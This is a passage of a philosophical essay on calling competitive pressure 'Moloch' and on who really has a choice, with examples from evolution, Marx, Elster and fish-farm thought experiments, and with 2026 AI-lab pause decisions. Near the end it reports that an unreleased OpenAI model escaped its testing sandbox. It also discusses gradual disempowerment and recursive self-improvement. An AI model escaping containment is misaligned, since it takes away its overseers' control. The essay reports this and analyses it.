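Persistence can come from different sources, though. If Steve's old farm starts filtering, the other 999 keep polluting for their own reasons, but none of them pollutes more to compensate. In Critch's economy, a company that refuses to automate loses business to one that has, so its refusal may change very little. The rule-makers may be competing too. In his third version, countries that regulate the companies strictly either relax their rules or lose importance to countries with looser ones. The county's fine works partly because the owners in Alexander's story have no second lake, in a more lenient county, where they could move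 their farms.

The stories can't show that a real economy would behave like this. Critch invented all of them and gave them the same ending, so they show only that he could imagine several routes to it. A fully automated company could also still work for its shareholders, who would presumably want drinking water to remain available. Critch avoids this objection by supposing that the companies' true objectives are opaque and result from how people trained the software. The ending therefore depends on the companies' objectives as well as on the pressure to compete.

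### The wording of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and states serve people fairly well largely because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Anyone who resisted replacing humans with AI would eventually lose their position to someone who didn't.

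Kulveit and colleagues write that this could happen without "any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", through "individuals and institutions following their local incentives". Those individuals and institutions are agents, but the warning doesn't depend on a hidden agent above them, even though Kulveit takes collective agents more seriously than most people do.

They call economies and states "misaligned", a word that AI researchers often use for a system with the wrong goals, but they define alignment in a footnote as the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. An economy can be misaligned in this sense without wanting anything.

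Their language comes closest to talk of Moloch when they imagine states run by AI. They write that such states might be "optimizing for their own persistence and power" and might view people as threats or inconveniences. This is easier to defend than the same claim about a competition, because a state has officials or machines that gather information, as well as budgets and a chain of command, so it could meet List and Pettit's conditions. Their claim that markets might "optimize" for the activities of AI systems requires only an as-if goal, since companies would make what AI systems paid for if those systems controlled most of the spending.

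They also expect resistance to attempts to limit AI's influence, and they give the kind of detail that "Moloch" leaves out. Companies that build AI have an incentive to oppose some regulation because it could reduce their future profits. People also gain more by evading a rule that sacrifices more value.

Describing competition without an agent doesn't establish that the process will continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. That would require companies, investors and governments to keep paying for the next step, and each might have reasons to stop.

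## Earlier disputes over personifying natural selection and capital

Charles Darwin's early readers objected to natural selection in much the same terms that critics now use about Moloch, and social theorists have had similar arguments about capital and society. Because these disputes are older, it is easier to see which figures of speech misled people and which did no lasting harm.

### "An active power or Deity"

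In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin argued that living things could become well adapted without a designer, through the same kind of selection that removes the artistic rats from Alexander's island. He called it natural selection by analogy with the selection pigeon breeders practice, and he often wrote as though nature were the breeder. Some critics objected that "selection" implied a conscious choice by the animals, and some even argued that the theory couldn't apply to plants because they have no will. Others said he spoke of natural selection as "an active power or Deity".

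Darwin defended the term "natural selection" in the third edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1861). He conceded that it was literally a "misnomer", which he changed to "false term" in 1869, according to Darwin Online's comparison of the editions. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the elective affinities of the elements, although an acid doesn't really elect the base it combines with, and that nobody objected when an author wrote that the attraction of gravity ruled the planets. He used "Nature" to mean only the combined action and product of many natural laws, and "laws" to mean only the sequence of events as people had established it. He thought such expressions were almost necessary for brevity and expected readers to forget these "superficial objections" once they got used to the wording.

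He then described a country whose climate changes. The proportions of its species would shift almost at once, and some species might die out. Because the inhabitants depend on one another, each of these changes would affect other species, and if the borders were open, new forms would move in. Nobody in this account selects anything, so a reader who disliked the word "selection" could remove it and keep the explanation.

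The comparison with gravity is a good defence, though Darwin's position was nearly the reverse of Newton's. When Newton published his law of gravity, he couldn't say what caused the attraction, and Leibniz accused him of bringing back occult qualities. Astronomers could safely speak of gravity ruling the planets because they could use the law to predict where a planet would be. Darwin couldn't have predicted which species would survive in his imaginary country, but he could explain step by step how some would replace others.

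Familiarity with the term didn't clear up the confusion as Darwin had hoped. In 1866 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the theory independently, wrote to him that many intelligent people still couldn't see that selection worked by itself. Wallace blamed the name, and mentioned a French critic who thought Darwin had failed to see that selection needed thought and direction. He suggested replacing the name with Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest". Darwin added the phrase to the fifth edition but also kept "natural selection", partly because "survival of the fittest" couldn't serve as the subject of a verb.

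So the wording did mislead some readers, but they could correct themselves by reading on. Readers can't do that when the explanation stops at the personified noun. *Revisiting Nature's "Unifying Patterns"* (2023) makes this complaint about the Biomimicry Institute's list of ten patterns in which nature "uses", "provides" and "builds" things. It argues that if nature were an all-powerful agent, scientists would have nothing left to explain.

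### Organisms and the process that shaped them

Biologists still often talk about agents, and Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, tried to work out when they should. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he separated two habits that are easy to confuse. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to keep animals from eating it is treating an evolved organism as an agent. A biologist who says that natural selection wanted to protect the cactus is treating the process as an agent. According to Robert A. Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers the first habit justified under certain conditions, but thinks the second often overreaches and causes confusion.

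His main condition for organisms is unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness (roughly, its success in leaving descendants). Some flowering plants partly fail this condition. Genes in their mitochondria can make the plant's male organs sterile. These genes are normally passed on through seeds and not pollen, so they leave more copies if the plant puts its resources into seeds. Most of the plant's other genes are passed on through both. Male sterility therefore makes sense as a goal of those mitochondrial genes, but not of the plant.

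Okasha examined the theories that might prove that selection also has a goal, to make fitness as high as possible, and concluded that they rely on assumptions that don't always hold. The idea can fail for trees in a crowded wood. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light and leaves more seedlings, so tall trees spread. Once they are all tall, each gets about as much light as when they were all short, but has a tall trunk to grow and maintain. An agent trying to maximize the trees' reproduction would have kept them short. It still makes sense, though, to treat each tree as an agent competing for light.

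"Moloch" is a name for a process, so using it is an example of the habit that Okasha distrusts. A company that has survived years of competition may well look as if somebody designed it to make money, but that doesn't show that competition was trying to produce such companies, any more than natural selection was trying to produce a tall forest.

The philosopher Walter Veit agrees with Okasha about the process. In *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), Veit grants that personifying selection can help learners, but thinks it probably does more harm than good because it has too often led people to believe that selection has a goal. He also notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

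The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner (2019) defends describing organisms as agents because it helps people reason. He says that people readily solve logical problems that would otherwise stump them when somebody rephrases them in terms of agents with goals, and that biologists who think this way are more likely to notice patterns than if they confined themselves to gene frequencies. This is a good reason to think in terms of agents when looking for a hypothesis, but a weaker reason to keep them in the finished explanation. It is weaker still when the supposed agent is a process, because Gardner is discussing organisms.

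In *Agential thinking* (2021), Veit describes an earlier exchange about whether such language does any harm. Peter Godfrey-Smith had called it "something of a trap" in 2009, because people who start thinking of little agents with agendas find it hard to stop, even when they know they are speaking metaphorically. Daniel Dennett replied that he had expected many bad examples in Godfrey-Smith's book and found none. Veit thinks Dennett was right to demand examples and tries to supply some. Anyone who claims the name Moloch misleads people would also need to give examples.

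Wilson objects instead that a determined speaker can defend calling almost anything an agent. If a plant's mitochondria make it sterile, one could say that the plant has decided to tolerate them. People have conflicting aims too, and we still call them agents. Wilson proposes moving to a smaller or larger agent only when necessary. His example is red fire ants, whose workers kill queens that differ from them at a particular gene. One can say that a version of the gene is eliminating its rival, but it may be enough to say that the workers attack queens they detect as different. By the same rule, nobody should appeal to Moloch when the fish farm owners' choices are enough to explain the outcome.

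None of this assumes that a cactus literally wants anything. Whether it does is a separate question, and biologists disagree about how widely agency extends. Some consider it a fundamental attribute of all life, while others allow it only to humans (Quanta Magazine, 2026). James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne, in *Biological agency*, reject the claim that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain. Even if they are wrong and organisms do have such agency, the process that produced them might not.

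### The blind idiot god

A writer can also personify a process to deny that it has a mind. Yudkowsky does this in *An Alien God* (2007), which Alexander's essay links to. He writes that there is no "Evolution Fairy" looking over nature and deciding what would be a good idea, and that no single Evolution directs both foxes and rabbits. Foxes look designed to catch rabbits and rabbits look designed to escape foxes, but a toaster's designer wouldn't give it one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Yudkowsky explains that some genes become more common among foxes because they help foxes catch rabbits, and others become more common among rabbits because they help rabbits escape.

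He worries that people say "evolution did it" much as others say "God did it". He thinks a theory's value comes from what it rules out. Selection doesn't produce traits merely to help another species, so rattlesnakes don't have rattles for the benefit of humans, as many people suppose. Genes for better rattles must have spread because rattles helped the snakes that had them, perhaps by making predators wary or drawing attention away from the head.

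Yudkowsky compares evolution to a god only after this. He says that evolution has no body, is at work everywhere and made us, but that it also has no mind and isn't nice. If it were a god, it would be Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. His example is old elephants, which starve after losing their last set of teeth, although a quick death would make no difference to how many young they leave. It would be easy to argue for this kindness to another person, but with evolution, he writes, "There's no one to argue with."

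Even the image of evolution as a blind idiot god can imply that evolution has a goal. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, another 2007 essay, Yudkowsky calls inclusive genetic fitness the "sole and absolute obsession of the blind idiot god". (Inclusive fitness also counts an organism's effect on the reproduction of its relatives.) Readers who took the obsession literally would expect human brains to check whether sex will lead to children before making it pleasant. The wording is harmless in context because Yudkowsky is pointing out that brains don't do this.

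Alexander borrows the phrase and applies it more widely. He calls evolution a "blind idiot alien god" when discussing how societies compete and survive, and uses the same phrase for whatever might inherit the earth from us in an economy that has discarded even consciousness. He also says that Moloch's gifts come from a "blind idiot process".

The phrase fits these cases less well because people, unlike genes, can foresee trouble and agree on limits. Readers can easily forget this if they picture evolution and competition between companies as the same blind idiot.

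Personification doesn't commit a writer to a particular mood. Yudkowsky ends by saying he likes having a creator he can outwit, while Alexander ends by calling for another god.

### Capitalists as personifications

In the preface to the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx reverses the personification in the Moloch metaphor by writing about people as if they were parts of a process. He says that he doesn't paint the capitalist or the landlord in rosy colours, but that he deals with individuals only as "personifications of economic categories", meaning that they stand for the relations and interests of a class. Because he regards the development of the economy as a process of natural history, he says his standpoint is the last that could hold individuals responsible for the relations that have made them what they are socially.

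This method doesn't imply that factory owners have no characters of their own. It works to the extent that kind and unkind owners behave alike. Marx thinks they do, because he sees competition as an external force that each capitalist has to obey.

He supports this with a footnote about twenty-six Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood and Sons, which petitioned in 1863 for a law on child labour. The firms deplored the existing conditions but said that no agreement among the manufacturers could prevent them. Alexander later made the same argument using the invented owners in his Filter Pact example.

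The petition also shows what the method leaves out. Competition can explain why none of the twenty-six firms cut children's hours on its own, but it is not enough to explain why these firms asked for a law when other employers had fought such laws. Explaining that requires knowing more about the owners than that they personified capital.

Marx's language could be as colourful as Alexander's. In *Capital*, he compares capital to a vampire that lives by sucking the labour of the living. The metaphor doesn't weaken his discussion of the working day, because he also explains what employers gain from longer hours and why a generous employer would lose business. Elsewhere he says that something benefits capital but doesn't explain how the benefit brought it about.

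### A purpose that belongs to nobody

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster attacked arguments of this second sort in "Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory" (1982). He objected to functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by the benefit it brings. In one of his examples, Marx observes that credit allows able people without money to become capitalists, and that this strengthens the rule of capital. Marx compares this to the medieval Church's recruitment of the best brains in the land, whatever their birth, which he calls a principal means of consolidating the Church's power.

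Elster could accept that social mobility has this effect. But the word "means" suggests that mobility exists because of the effect, and Marx doesn't identify anybody who arranged it for that reason. Elster complains that such an explanation includes a purpose but no one who has it. "Moloch" gives the explanation a grammatical subject without identifying anyone who could have arranged the outcome.

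Elster did think that functional explanations could be valid. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he had set out five conditions for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group:

- the practice has the effect in question;
- the effect benefits the group;
- the people who follow the practice don't intend the effect;
- the group doesn't recognize the effect, or doesn't realize that the practice causes it;
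- the effect keeps the practice going through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The conditions about intention and knowledge exclude cases where people keep up a practice for its benefit, because their own purpose then explains what they do. Biologists have the feedback loop, which social theorists often lack. Spines protect a cactus, protected cacti leave more seedlings, and the seedlings grow spines. Elster cited a social argument of the same form from economists, who said that firms follow profitable rules of thumb because the market eliminates firms with unprofitable ones, and this argument doesn't require firms to know why their rules work.

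### Why would Moloch keep wages low?

"Moloch keeps wages low in the sweatshops" fairly summarizes one of Alexander's examples. It can mean that low wages persist because they keep each firm in business, or that they persist because they leave workers too weak to organize against the owners. Elster's conditions give different results for these two explanations.

| Elster's condition | Low wages keep a firm in business | Low wages keep workers too weak to organize |
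|---|---|---|
| Low wages have this effect | Met | Plausible, but needs evidence |
| The effect benefits a group | Met, for the firms that pay low wages | Met, for the owners as a class |
| The owners don't intend the effect | Not met | Met, if each owner thinks only of his own costs |
| The group doesn't see the connection | Not met | Possibly met |
| The effect keeps wages low through feedback | Met, since firms that pay more go bankrupt | Not met |

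The explanation that owners pay low wages to stay in business fails two of the five conditions, but that doesn't make it a worse explanation. Alexander's owner pays low wages because he knows he would go bankrupt otherwise, so his own purpose explains them. If owners instead copied the wages of whoever was still in business, without knowing why those wages worked, all five conditions would hold and selection would explain the wages.

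The explanation about weak workers may meet more of the conditions, but it fails the feedback condition. If workers throughout the trade are too weak to organize, owners who pay well benefit as much as owners who pay badly, so the low payers gain no advantage that would help them survive or lead others to copy them. The benefit, even if real, therefore does not explain the low wages. An employers' association that punished generous owners could provide that feedback, but then the purpose would be the association's, and it would be clearer to name the association.

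Elster also warned that a writer can nearly always find a benefit by changing the time scale. If a law costs employers money now, the writer can say it protects capitalism in the long run. Someone who believes that Moloch sets working conditions could likewise explain a shorter working day as a trick to keep workers fit for more work. We can't use an explanation that fits longer and shorter hours equally well to predict which will occur.

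The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who had used functional explanations to defend Marx's theory of history in a 1978 book, thought Elster was asking for too much. In his reply to Elster, he agreed that some mechanism must connect a benefit to what it explains, but argued that we can reasonably accept the explanation before we know the mechanism. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and naturalists could have had good reason to believe this before Darwin showed how it might come about.

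According to Cohen, the evidence for such an explanation is that a practice tends to appear where it would be beneficial. Suppose that factories grow in industries where large factories produce more cheaply, and stay small in others. We could be fairly confident that the savings explain their size without knowing whether managers foresaw them or large firms drove small ones out of business.

Elster answered that a pattern like this can be spurious, because something else may have caused both parts of it. For example, sweatshop owners in a country with five applicants for every job can pay low wages and replace anyone who goes on strike. A researcher comparing countries might find that low wages and weak unions went together and conclude that wages were low in order to weaken the unions, when the shortage of jobs had caused both.

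Cohen seems right that a benefit can explain something before anybody knows the mechanism. Astronomers similarly relied on Newton's law of gravity without knowing what caused gravity. But their law was precise and had survived many checks, and Cohen also asks for a pattern that holds across cases. Someone who can't describe the mechanism behind Moloch would need to show a similarly reliable pattern. A list of bad outcomes isn't enough, because it leaves out the competitions that turned out well.

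### Society as a distributor of rewards

Even when the mechanism is known, a verb can mislead if it describes something else. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar complaint about the word "society" in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976). He argued that nobody distributes rewards in a market, although people ask whether society does so justly. What someone earns depends on what other people choose to buy, and on luck as well as skill. In his view, only human conduct can be just or unjust, so those words don't apply to a result that nobody intended or foresaw. He wrote that society had become "the new deity to which we complain", and he regarded this as a relic of the habit of seeing a person behind every orderly process.

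Economists can explain fairly well how prices and wages form, so a sentence such as "society rewards fishermen badly" has a mechanism behind it. But "rewards" wrongly suggests that someone has considered what fishermen deserve and could reconsider. Saying that buyers won't pay much for fish avoids that suggestion.

Hayek's objection has limits, since he accepted that we could ask whether a government that fixed everyone's income had done so justly. Even in a market, legislators set taxes and property rules and can foresee some of the results, so we can question their decisions without imagining that society made them.

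So the personification is safe when the speaker knows a mechanism that does what the verb describes. "Moloch keeps wages low" is safe shorthand if he means that firms which pay more go bankrupt, and if that is true of the trade he is talking about. "Moloch keeps the workers weak" isn't safe until he can explain how their weakness leads any owner to pay less. If he says that Moloch punishes generous owners, bankruptcy explains their losses, but he should be ready to drop "punishes", because a generous owner with a cheaper source of cloth would stay in business.

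## Finding who had a choice

A sweatshop owner who would go bankrupt if he paid more has little choice about wages. Alexander makes a much wider claim when he writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter". His fish farm example is a good test of that claim because he gives figures for what restraint would have cost each owner.

### The first owner to pollute and the last

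An owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting his filter, no matter how many others have already done so. But his earnings if he keeps it running vary greatly with the number of owners who have disconnected theirs.

| Other farms already polluting | His monthly profit if he filters | His monthly profit if he pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $699 |
| 700 | $0 | $299 |
| 701 | −$1 | $298 |
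| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

Steve could have kept earning $700 a month, but he disconnected his filter to earn $999. The last owner still filtering disconnects his to stop losing $299 a month. A farm with a filter loses money only when more than 700 others pollute. So if the owners disconnect one at a time, the first 701 could each have kept filtering without losing money, and only the last 299 couldn't.

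An owner who only breaks even has nothing to live on, so suppose each owner needs $400 a month, a figure that is not Alexander's. The first 301 owners to disconnect their filters could have kept them and still earned that much. The next 299 could earn it only by polluting, and only until more of their neighbours disconnected. By the time the remaining 400 decided, neither choice would earn them $400.

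The owners gradually lose the freedom to filter because earlier owners disconnected their filters while they could still comfortably afford to run them. A visitor who arrives after the last filter has been turned off will meet a thousand people who can't afford to filter. If he blames Moloch, he is roughly right about the last few hundred, but he also excuses Steve. To find out who had a choice, he would have to ask in what order they disconnected.

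He should also ask what else they could have done, since an owner who can't afford his filter can still write to the county.

### Room to spare

Competitors outside thought experiments are usually under less pressure than the last owner at the lake, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He thinks people despair because they assume that a competitor must make any sacrifice that would strengthen it, or lose to one that does. They are picturing something close to perfect competition, in which so many sellers offer the same thing that none can earn more than it needs to survive.

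Mowshowitz lists cases that have turned out better than this picture predicts. Coffee isn't regularly poisoned, and employers often pay more than the minimum wage. Most countries spend a moderate share of their income on their armies, and local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike.

Nintil makes a similar point about Alexander's sweatshop. Under perfect competition the owner has no choice, but only because economists define perfect competition that way, and no real market fits the definition. Suppose one company offers hard work for high pay and another offers less of both. Both can survive, because each will eventually run out of workers who want its terms. Competitors can even agree to stop competing. When people stopped buying televisions with cathode-ray tubes, the tube makers formed a cartel and reduced production in an orderly way.

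These examples show that calling a situation competitive isn't enough to establish that someone in it had no choice. We also need facts about him, such as how much profit he was making and how quickly his rivals could have taken his customers. But the examples don't show that every competitor had a choice. Coffee may be free of poison because inspectors test it, and the growers might behave worse without that rule. The tube makers' customers may also have paid for the cartel.

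### Harm without a wrongdoer

Someone can have a choice without being to blame for the result. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the term "structural injustice" for harm that many people produce while acting within accepted rules, without any single wrongdoer causing it.

Her main example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy can't find anything affordable near her job, so she spends her savings on a car that would let her live farther away. Then a landlord asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has. She and her children may become homeless, although nobody she dealt with broke the law or treated her unfairly.

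Young thought that everyone whose ordinary actions keep such a process going has a responsibility to work with others to change it. This responsibility looks forward, whereas courts and moral critics look back at a harm and single out whoever did wrong. She accepted that they should keep doing so where somebody has done wrong, but thought that looking for a culprit was the wrong response to a case like this. People have more of the forward-looking responsibility if they have more power over the process or gain more from it. Victims may share it too, because they have the strongest interest in change. Marx had declined to hold individual capitalists responsible for the relations that made them what they were. Young could agree that they were blameless and still expect them to work to change those relations.

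Martha Nussbaum argued in her foreword to the book that if people have a responsibility to change something and do nothing year after year, at some point they must be to blame. Otherwise the responsibility is always about the future, and nobody can ever have failed in it. Her objection seems right, and it applies to the lake. Perhaps nobody should blame an owner for the first month of pollution, but after ten years of refusing to discuss a contract he has done something wrong.

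The political theorist Maeve McKeown gives more weight to power. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she sorts structural injustice into three kinds, according to what powerful people could do about it. It is pure if nobody intends it and nobody can fix it, avoidable if somebody could fix it but doesn't, and deliberate if the people who could end it keep it going because they benefit.

The dirty lake might be a pure case if there were no government or other means of enforcing a pact. It is avoidable once a county knows about the filters and has the power to impose a fine. It would become deliberate if, say, an owner who sold bottled water to the others got his friends on the county council to block the fine to protect his sales. The fish, the filters and the $299 would be the same in all three cases.

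A speaker who says that Moloch fouled the lake and nobody had a choice is in effect saying that the case is pure. He may be right, but he has to check, and these questions would help him:

- What else could this person have done, alone or with others?
- What would restraint have cost him, and could he have afforded it?
- Would a rival have done the same thing, as soon and with as much harm?
- Who wrote the rules that made it pay, and who could change them?
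- Who gained?

The answers may point to different people. Mike gained most from staying out of the Filter Pact but could not impose a fine. The officials who had that power gained nothing from the pollution.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Steve can't defend polluting the lake by saying, as people under competitive pressure often do, that a rival would have done the same. If he keeps his filter on, no other farm produces that waste instead, and each of the other 999 owners is $1 a month better off. Others will pollute too, but his waste still does harm.

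The defence works better when rivals compete to do one particular job. Suppose a factory wants a haulier to dump its waste in a river, which will do $1,000 of damage. Rosa can take the contract, but if she refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival will take it. If he would do the same damage, her refusal prevents only $100 of damage on average. If he is careless and would do $1,200 of damage, the expected damage after she refuses is $1,080, which is $80 more than if she had taken the job. So Rosa needs to know how likely the rival is to take the contract and how careful he would be, and she has an obvious temptation to overestimate that likelihood and underestimate his care.

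Even good guesses might not settle the matter. In a 1973 example by Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can get a job developing them. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could still reasonably refuse, because each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions that we don't have for other people's.

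At most, the defence excuses Rosa for taking the contract. It doesn't excuse her for spilling waste on the road, because her rival didn't make her drive badly. It also doesn't excuse her if she campaigns against a law that would forbid both of them to dump. That law would stop her rival from taking the job in her place, which would remove her reason for taking it, so she ought to welcome the law if she meant what she said.

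Two firms can also each use the defence by pointing to the other. Each then relies on a prediction about the other, and both predictions may come true only because neither firm has asked whether the other would stop. These firms have a strong reason to talk, if the law allows it.

### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Tegmark said in 2023 that "we" had no choice but to fall for Moloch's trick and race to build AI. In 2026, two companies in that race made decisions about slowing down and published enough of their reasons for outsiders to ask what choice they had.

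Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026 in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

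GovAI describes the main justification as a collective action problem. How dangerous AI becomes depends on all the leading developers, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy on this point. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused and others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

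This is Rosa's argument with a careless rival added, and it could well be correct. It depends on two predictions, that rivals wouldn't slow down if Anthropic did and that they would take less care than Anthropic. Since Anthropic didn't pause, nobody has tested either. The argument is also about stopping while everyone else carries on, and is much weaker as a case against a delay of a few weeks.

Anthropic chose how to respond to the pressure, however strong it was. It was like an owner who leaves the Filter Pact while his filter is still running because he doubts that the others will keep theirs on. Leaving may be sensible, but he could also have stayed until keeping the promise became expensive, or offered a narrower promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might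 do so if other developers made no similar commitments. That makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but it also confirms that Anthropic had a choice.

Readers disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at the forum LessWrong quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said developers would delay a model "if needed" until protections were ready. The commenter conceded that this didn't explicitly mention pausing alone, but thought "unless other groups are not also delaying" was an odd way to read it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought the company was giving up firm commitments and relying on arguments it found reasonable. He still gave it credit for admitting this openly instead of first breaking a commitment in silence.

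The policy still addresses what rivals do. Version 3.0's appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors" remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

### Companies that stopped anyway

In August, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for testing models, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

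OpenAI stopped again in September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They added that it increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers kept to comparable standards.

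OpenAI's executives evidently believed that the company could survive a pause while its rivals kept working. Even if an escape left OpenAI no choice but to pause, the pressure to be cautious after the accident outweighed the pressure to compete.

The cost of the pauses is harder to estimate because Altman and Brockman gave no figure. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of its new Astra model had left it short of computing power. A firm that is turning customers away isn't close to bankruptcy from a lack of customers. But when computing power is that scarce, any that a company sets aside for safety work could have been earning money.

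Anthropic is a clearer case, because its delay didn't follow an accident. It had planned to begin its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in November. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining would start in January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by then. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

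During the delay, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

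Investors didn't obviously punish it. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and the price had dipped below that the week before. On the morning of the announcement, the shares were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since Amodei had also written that Claude was speeding up the company's work on its own software. Mynavi News connects that remark with falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and other software firms that day.

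Anthropic also limited how it would use its own models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. The restriction slows Anthropic somewhat, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But Anthropic can keep using its older models during the 14 days, and it can use the new one for safety research.

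In the same essay, Amodei proposed that the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model in this way. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic has agreed to wait alone. The gap may be a sign of competitive pressure, since an owner at the lake who would sign a pact but won't filter without one is in a similar position. It could also reflect how cautious Anthropic wanted to be in what Amodei calls an experiment, and he says the period may grow.

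The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes what he considers the optimistic assumption that rapid self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. After reading the new figures, he changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85. Someone who accepts his view of the danger will think that Anthropic had a choice and made the wrong one, not that it had no choice.

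### Agreeing to slow down

OpenAI's leaders had begun asking for joint action before their September pause. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the appeal. Two days later, Siddiqui reported that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies.

Staff at the leading developers had pressed for something similar in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, whose title Amodei took up in an essay the same month. Employees can't call off a training run, but companies compete for them, so they have more influence than the fish farmers' customers. Amodei says that when he recruits people who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the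 practice.

In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman then said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was promising to copy a rival that had accepted a restriction, whereas the owners at the lake copied Steve when he disconnected his filter. This restriction was easy to accept, though, because outside evaluators don't by themselves slow anything down.

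Outlook India reports that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company can do that without anyone else's agreement, but it could still use the withheld model privately to build the next one, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

Amodei's reason for building AI at all is partly a version of "if I don't, someone else will". He writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". How much this argument excuses depends on how close behind those powers are. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* describes the democracies as having a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient in frontier models. With such a lead, they could slow down somewhat without a rival taking their place. Amodei draws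 much the same conclusion. He opposes a halt but supports going slower, so he uses the argument to defend building AI but not the present speed of development.

He also doesn't say that competition prevented a pause when Tegmark's institute asked for one in 2023. He thinks a pause would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak for developers to learn much about the dangers by studying them. Whether or not he is right, that is a reason for declining to pause, and developers would need a reason only if they had a choice.

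Companies that want to slow down together face an obstacle that Alexander's fish farmers didn't. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by several companies to stop developing better products looks much like the tube makers' cartel. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent even a pause that outsiders could verify. Amodei also writes that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. An executive who wants an agreement but can't lawfully make one is constrained. But legislators wrote the antitrust laws and can make an exception, so they do have a choice.

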